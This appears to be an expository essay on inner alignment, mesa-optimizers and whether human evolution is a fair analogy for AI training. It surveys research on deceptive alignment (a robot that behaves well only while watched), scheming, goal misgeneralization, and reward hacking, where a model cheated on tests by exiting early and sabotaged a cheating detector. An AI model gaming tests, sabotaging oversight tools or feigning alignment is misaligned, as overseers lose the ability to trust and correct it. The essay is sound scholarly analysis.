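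The definition concerns a system's internal workings, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do that. Watt's governor, Dawkins's example of a machine with a goal, is not an optimizer either, because it responds to the engine's speed without comparing alternatives. His animal that imagines several actions and rejects the fatal ones is much closer to being one.

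Training a neural network involves one optimizer, the learning algorithm, which searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal, they call it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") and its goal the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever goal happened to produce good performance in training. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes what the whole network computes, not a small agent hidden inside it.

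Outer alignment is the problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. A developer could solve the first problem without solving the second.

Their illustration is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward cannot distinguish an agent with one goal from an agent with the other. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it goes to the blue doors, its goal was robustly aligned. If it navigates skilfully to the red objects, it was only pseudo-aligned, because its abilities carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal did not. It may also fail to reach either.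 This hypothetical example shows that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, but not which goal a real network would learn.

Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect mesa-optimizers in varied environments. Suppose the base optimizer can supply *P* units of optimization, to spread over *N* kinds of situation that each require different behaviour. Building a network that can do *x* units of searching for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of them. The optimization available in each situation is then

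(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

The network can apply all of its planning, *x*, to whatever situation it is in, while the base optimizer has to divide its effort, *P*, among all the situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *P* is 1,000 units and that producing a planner that contributes 10 units uses up 200 of them. With ten kinds of situation, each gets 100 units without the planner and 90 with it. With a hundred kinds, the figures are 10 and 18. "Risks from Learned Optimization" called this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and compared plants, which follow fairly simple inherited rules, with animals, whose nervous systems let them work out responses on the spot.

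The passage on evolution itself comes early in the paper and matches the terms like this:

| In the theory | In evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Natural selection | Usually gradient descent |
| Base objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | The reward or measure of error used in training |
| Mesa-optimizer | A human brain | A trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal |
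| Mesa-objective | Human goals | The goal that network searches for |

Hubinger and colleagues add that people tend not to value the frequency of their genes, so when they pursue their own ends in new ways, they can do very badly by evolution's standard, for example by deciding not to have children. The passage cites no biologist. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues warn that the real situation is more complicated and that the comparison would not survive intense scrutiny. They offer it only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

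If brains fit the definition, they are an existence proof that one optimizer can produce another with a different objective. That fit is less certain than the table suggests, because nobody has found an explicit objective function in a brain. The paper notes that selection acts on DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. According to the paper, existing systems in 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and nobody knew whether future systems would.

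### The heavier use of the comparison in 2022

In April 2022, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained the theory to a wide audience in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, which uses contraception as its main example. Before contraceptives existed, sex led to reproduction reliably enough that there was little selection pressure for a better motive. Alexander observed that he knows why evolution gave him a sex drive, and that knowing this does not make him want to reproduce instead. He said that he did want children, but because he likes them, and that he had no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

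He also used an imaginary strawberry-picking robot to explain deceptive alignment, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a misaligned system that behaves as if aligned during training. The robot learns to throw strawberries at the brightest object, which in the sunny training field is the metal bucket. A simple robot tested at night throws them at a streetlight, and its programmers correct it. A robot clever enough to foresee the correction puts the strawberries in the bucket until its programmers are no longer watching.

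Two other texts of that year used evolution to support a prediction. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argued that even hard training on an exact, simple objective does not give the trained system that objective as its own goal, and he cited selection for inclusive fitness as a real-world case. He also argued that once capabilities start to generalize far, they generalize further than alignment, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which provide a correction in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. No comparable feedback corrects a goal that fits the training objective in familiar conditions but departs from it in unfamiliar ones. Humans could therefore reason well enough to land on the Moon without their motives staying tied to fitness.

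Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, called the predicted moment the "sharp left turn". He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point begin to extend far beyond its training, into fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its apparent alignment would not. He compared this to human evolution. Apes ate and mated because of hunger and pleasure, and could not have done so by reasoning about fitness. When their descendants became able to reason that way, they did not switch to pursuing fitness, and they invented condoms.

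Hubinger and colleagues had already written that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective did not. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and expected this to happen. Contraception supports part of their case, because it shows that a creature can understand what selection favoured and still not want it. But a single case cannot show how often this happens. Their expectation depends largely on the argument about feedback, a claim about learning in general that needs evidence from outside biology.

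These alignment texts usually describe the objective as the organism's inclusive fitness, whereas Dawkins described it as the replication of genes. Some mix the two. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes evolution as "obsessed" with inclusive fitness but also as counting the copies a gene produces. The difference hardly matters to the contraception example, since a couple who choose to have no children are not trying to maximize either quantity. It matters more to Yudkowsky's claim that the objective is exact and simple, because meiotic drive can favour a gene that lowers its carrier's fertility.

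The example has since become part of ordinary teaching. Hanada's (2026) lecture notes for university students, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduce inner alignment with the examples of contraception and the taste for sweet food, and describe the objective even more loosely, as "leaving more offspring". Hanada also gives a machine learning example, an image classifier that learned to treat white animals as dogs because the rule worked on its training pictures.

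## Whether the model fits trained AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Contraception is evidence about neural networks only to the extent that training a network resembles natural selection. From 2022, several writers in the alignment field argued that the resemblance is poor, and others defended the comparison.

### Evolution as the designer of a learning process

According to Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, the usual comparison pairs gradient descent with the wrong process. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he divided every learning system, living or artificial, into three levels:

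| What the level does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner picks up | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the situation at hand | Activity of neurons | Numbers the network computes for one input |

Gradient descent changes a model's weights, much as experience changes the connections in a brain, whereas natural selection acts on the genome. On this view, a training run resembles a lifetime, and evolution resembles the process in which researchers try out training methods and keep the better ones.

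Alignment writers had compared the ancestral environment to training and the modern world to what follows training. Pope replied that people alive today never trained in the ancestral environment. They are new learners with much the same genome as their ancestors, and they grew up in a world with ice cream. When someone eats it, her inherited reward circuits respond and she becomes more inclined to seek it out. Pope's lesson for developers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this is not easy, because developers often use a trained reward function whose exact shape they do not know.

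Dawkins's saccharine example supports Pope's account of the mechanism, because the fault lies in the inherited list of rewards, not in the learning. A developer who chooses a poor reward makes a similar mistake. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this mistake is closer to outer misalignment than to the inner misalignment the example usually illustrates.

Pope thought that networks almost never come to want what their training rewards. His examples were language models, which predict text without any apparent desire to predict it well, and people, whose brains constantly learn to predict what they will see next, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the task easier. He later conceded that he had overstated the human case a little. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a trained system's goals will usually differ from the training criterion, but they disagree about whether developers can foresee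 and steer the difference.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applied the same distinction to Soares's prediction of a sudden jump in abilities. He assumed that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. Most animals lose nearly all of that learning when they die. Pope calculated that once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. The inputs are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still leave a very large gap. Pope argued that AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, because no sane developer would run a billion steps of learning, throw away the result and then make one small change to the training code.

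A commenter on the essay pointed out that farming brought another jump, long after culture began, which this account does not explain. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected to Pope's further claim that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting AI progress, because few historical comparisons would survive a rule that excludes every case whose mechanism we understand and cannot find in AI. That is fair, but Pope's main point does not depend on the rule. If culture caused the human jump by getting round a bottleneck, the jump is weak evidence about systems without that bottleneck.

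Newer training methods may bring the two levels back. Developers now use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make language models reason at length before they answer. While its weights stay fixed, a model can try an approach, correct a mistake and change course. The weights change only afterwards, often according to whether the final answer was right. This process looks more like an organism's life followed by selection than earlier training did.

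The likeness has limits. Developers can score the reasoning as well as the answer, whereas selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also starts each problem with the knowledge already in its weights, including a good deal about what people value. It also takes far fewer steps between corrections. If each word of reasoning counts as a step, a model that writes 50,000 words before each correction takes 50,000 steps, and Pope's figure for a human generation is more than 20,000 times that.

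### Whether the criterion holds still

A different objection draws on the biologists' doubts about what selection optimizes. If a moth breeder keeps only pale moths, genes for paleness will have the highest fitness in his collection. But he selected for pale wings, and fitness only measures how strongly he favoured them. In the wild, the favoured trait can change. Pale peppered moths did well in England until soot blackened their surroundings, then dark moths did well until the air cleared and pale ones recovered.

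Some bacterial populations go through a repeating cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills off its rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, and once none of them make the poison, making the antidote does too. Bacteria that stop making the antidote are defenceless, so a poisoner can spread again.

On this view, selection never gave people a fixed target to stray from. They still want sex and children, as their ancestors did, and they weighed children against other things long before modern contraception. Foragers tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. By contrast, a developer who trains a network to classify pictures applies the same criterion throughout training, so the network may keep to its task more reliably than people kept to maximizing fitness.

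Reinforcement learning fits that description less well, especially when several agents train against one another. A Go program playing copies of itself may win with a trick early on and lose with it once its opponents have learned the defence. Winning remains the criterion throughout, just as the bacteria that spread at each stage are always those that leave more copies than their rivals. A constant criterion also doesn't determine which goal a network will learn. The reward in Hubinger and colleagues' maze of red doors never changes, yet it fits two different goals.

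The objection is stronger against the claim that human history shows how *far* an AI's behaviour will stray. Most people still do recognisably human things for recognisably human reasons. Even so, old motives can lead to very new behaviour in a creature that reasons. Fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but they first led people to eradicate a disease, smallpox, in the twentieth century.

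### Counting descendants

Jacob Cannell accepted the comparison with evolution but drew the opposite lesson, that evolution had succeeded in aligning humans. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measured success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and by that measure put humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. He argued that an AI disaster would correspond to a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and archaeologists have found no ruins from such a species.

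A commenter replied that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whatever happens to the total. A gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other animals will take over, even if each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction and the species shrinks. One doubter, who had already read *The Selfish Gene* when someone pointed him or her to it, objected that a gene could then score perfectly by taking over a population while cutting it from a million to ten. Selection can work this way, as the hawks and doves show on a smaller scale, though it does sound absurd as a definition of success.

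A large population also doesn't show that its members were trying to produce one, since Dawkins's songbirds can be numerous without caring about genes. Cannell's better point is that an agent's motives can differ from what it was selected for without ruining the outcome. If an AI wanted something slightly different from what its developers intended but still gave them a far better world by their own standards, few of them would complain. The human record is consistent with that so far, although Cannell acknowledged that a species that had failed would not be here to observe the outcome.

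Small families may be good for the genes after all. Lack's birds have more surviving young when they lay fewer eggs, and parents in rich countries might have more descendants in the long run if they give every advantage to one or two children. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009.

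By then the generations overlapped, so the researchers needed one measure that covered them all. For each descendant they estimated the number of children still to come, given the person's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by relatedness to the original cohort member (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and so on) and added up the results.

People in the cohort had 1.7 children on average. Long-term fitness rose with the number of children in nearly a straight line across the whole range, with a correlation of 0.84. If small families had an advantage in later generations, fitness would have risen only up to some moderate number of children and then leveled off or fallen. The straight line is more informative than the correlation, because some correlation is inevitable when more children usually means more descendants to count.

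Small families did bring other benefits. Cohort members from families with one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and had higher incomes, and some of the advantage lasted to the great-grandchildren of the original parents. But it did not lead to better survival, more marriages or more children in the later generations.

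The study covers one part of one country with a generous welfare state, and Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data. Within those limits, it provides the evidence that Dawkins did not offer when he called small families a rebellion against the genes. It also fits the view that people still follow old motives. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan had proposed that humans evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once led to more surviving children. The study does not affect Cannell's total, since a species can be extremely numerous while many of its members leave far fewer descendants than they could.

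### How much the human case adds

A person might already accept that training constrains a system only in the situations that occur in training, and that many different goals would produce the same behaviour there. It is not obvious that learning about human motives should worry this person more. If humans had cared only about spreading their genes, that might have been a more alarming precedent.

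Violence is a useful test of the model. Killing other people usually reduced our ancestors' reproductive success but sometimes increased it, and most people today have a strong aversion to it. That aversion has carried over to the modern world fairly well, though it varies between people and seems weaker when the method is unlike anything in the ancestral past, such as a drone strike. This would be mildly reassuring about AI systems trained not to kill if their training resembled human evolution more closely. Contraception is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that a system will naturally learn the goal its training was meant to teach. Beyond that, the case for expecting a trained system's goals to differ from the intended ones rests mainly on the general argument about training.

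Human evolution also differs from AI training in what the learner could understand. No early human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to it. A language model learns concepts such as honesty from text before developers start rewarding it for being honest. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), suggested that in a closer comparison evolution would select among whole brains that could already represent fitness. Nobody knows what that would have produced. However, early humans did understand what grandchildren were, and selection did not make wanting as many as possible their ruling desire, even though it would have served fitness fairly well.

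Carlsmith also used the human case to question the common fear that AI systems may become "schemers", which perform well in training as a way of getting power later. Many people have long-term goals and know how natural selection works, but they don't try to maximize their descendants as a means to those goals, and they willingly use condoms. So a system with long-term goals may not find scheming the obvious strategy. The comparison is loose, because natural selection puts very little pressure on any one person within a lifetime, while training can put a great deal on a network.

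### The 2025 book and a reply

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their example of sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy, closely resembles Dawkins's example of saccharine, but they put more weight on unpredictability. An observer who knew only what selection rewarded could not have foreseen sucralose. In their view, training an AI to be helpful will likewise give it preferences that fit the training but lead to strange behavior once the AI has more options.

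*The evolution argument sucks*, an essay on LessWrong, first objects to the biology in *The Selfish Gene*. It says the book gives genes the "goal" of making as many copies of a molecule as possible. An animal could easily duplicate its DNA several times in every cell, but animals don't do this because copies that never reach a new individual do not increase fitness. The essay tentatively traces the confusion to Dawkins's use of the word "gene". This criticism is harsh, since Dawkins defined a gene by its survival through many generations.

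The essay's better objection is that perhaps no genome of reasonable size could guarantee that every adult, in any environment, wanted one highly abstract thing, though some arrangement of a brain's connections surely could produce that want. If so, evolution's failure would suggest that developers cannot align an AI merely by choosing its training code, which no developer is trying to do. The essay accepts Hubinger and colleagues' modest claim that a selection process *can* produce something with goals other than what it was selected for. It recommends basing any stronger claim on the direct evidence now available about trained AI systems.

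### Evidence from trained systems

In an early experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin on the way. The experiment was a working version of the red-door maze. The failure became much rarer when they varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, but developers can use this remedy only if they have noticed the ambiguity in those levels.

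*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that was closer to current practice. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the training. When asked to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

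In another version of the training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Much the same rewarded behaviour led to very different conduct elsewhere, depending on whether the training presented cheating as acceptable.

These findings partly support both camps. The trouble began when training rewarded a bad action, as Pope would expect, but the reward did not determine what the model learned from it, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The remedy has no parallel in evolution, because animals are never told that sweetness is only a stand-in for food. The researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks where those methods would work, so their percentages do not measure how often ordinary training goes wrong.

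### AI systems as the replicators

Dawkins's theory can also apply to AI in a different way, with AI systems, or the designs behind them, as the replicators. Developers copy and modify these systems, and some designs spread while others disappear. Some writers fear that this selection will favour the drives of evolved animals, including self-preservation, dominance and the hoarding of resources. Dawkins said in August 2026 that a goal of self-preservation might emerge in AI.

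In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich found this argument uncompelling as it stands. They drew on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. A process resembles natural selection in the wild less as intelligent agents exert more top-down control over it. They compared AI development to domestication, in which people choose which animals to breed and can favor docile, obedient ones. The designs that spread would still be selfish in Dawkins's sense, because their effects would promote their spread, but in dogs those effects include being gentle with children.

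Domestication depends on the breeder, and AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of designing their successors. In mathematical modelling of this situation, fitness, meaning a design's success in getting reproduced, need not rise over the generations. But it does concentrate at the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

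High fitness is good for people only if it goes with real usefulness. Suppose that people or AI systems reproduce designs in proportion to a score, which is a design's usefulness plus whatever deception adds. An honest design with a usefulness of 10 scores 10, while a design with a usefulness of 8 whose deception adds 4 scores 12. The ratio of deceptive to honest designs then grows by a fifth each generation, so if the two start out equally common, the deceptive design is about six times as common after ten generations. These numbers are invented, but the deceptive design gains on the honest one whenever deception adds more to the score than the loss of usefulness takes away. Domestication does not prevent this, because breeders can select only on what they can judge. Tests that deception could not influence would reverse the result, since the honest design would still score 10 and the deceptive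 one would score only 8.
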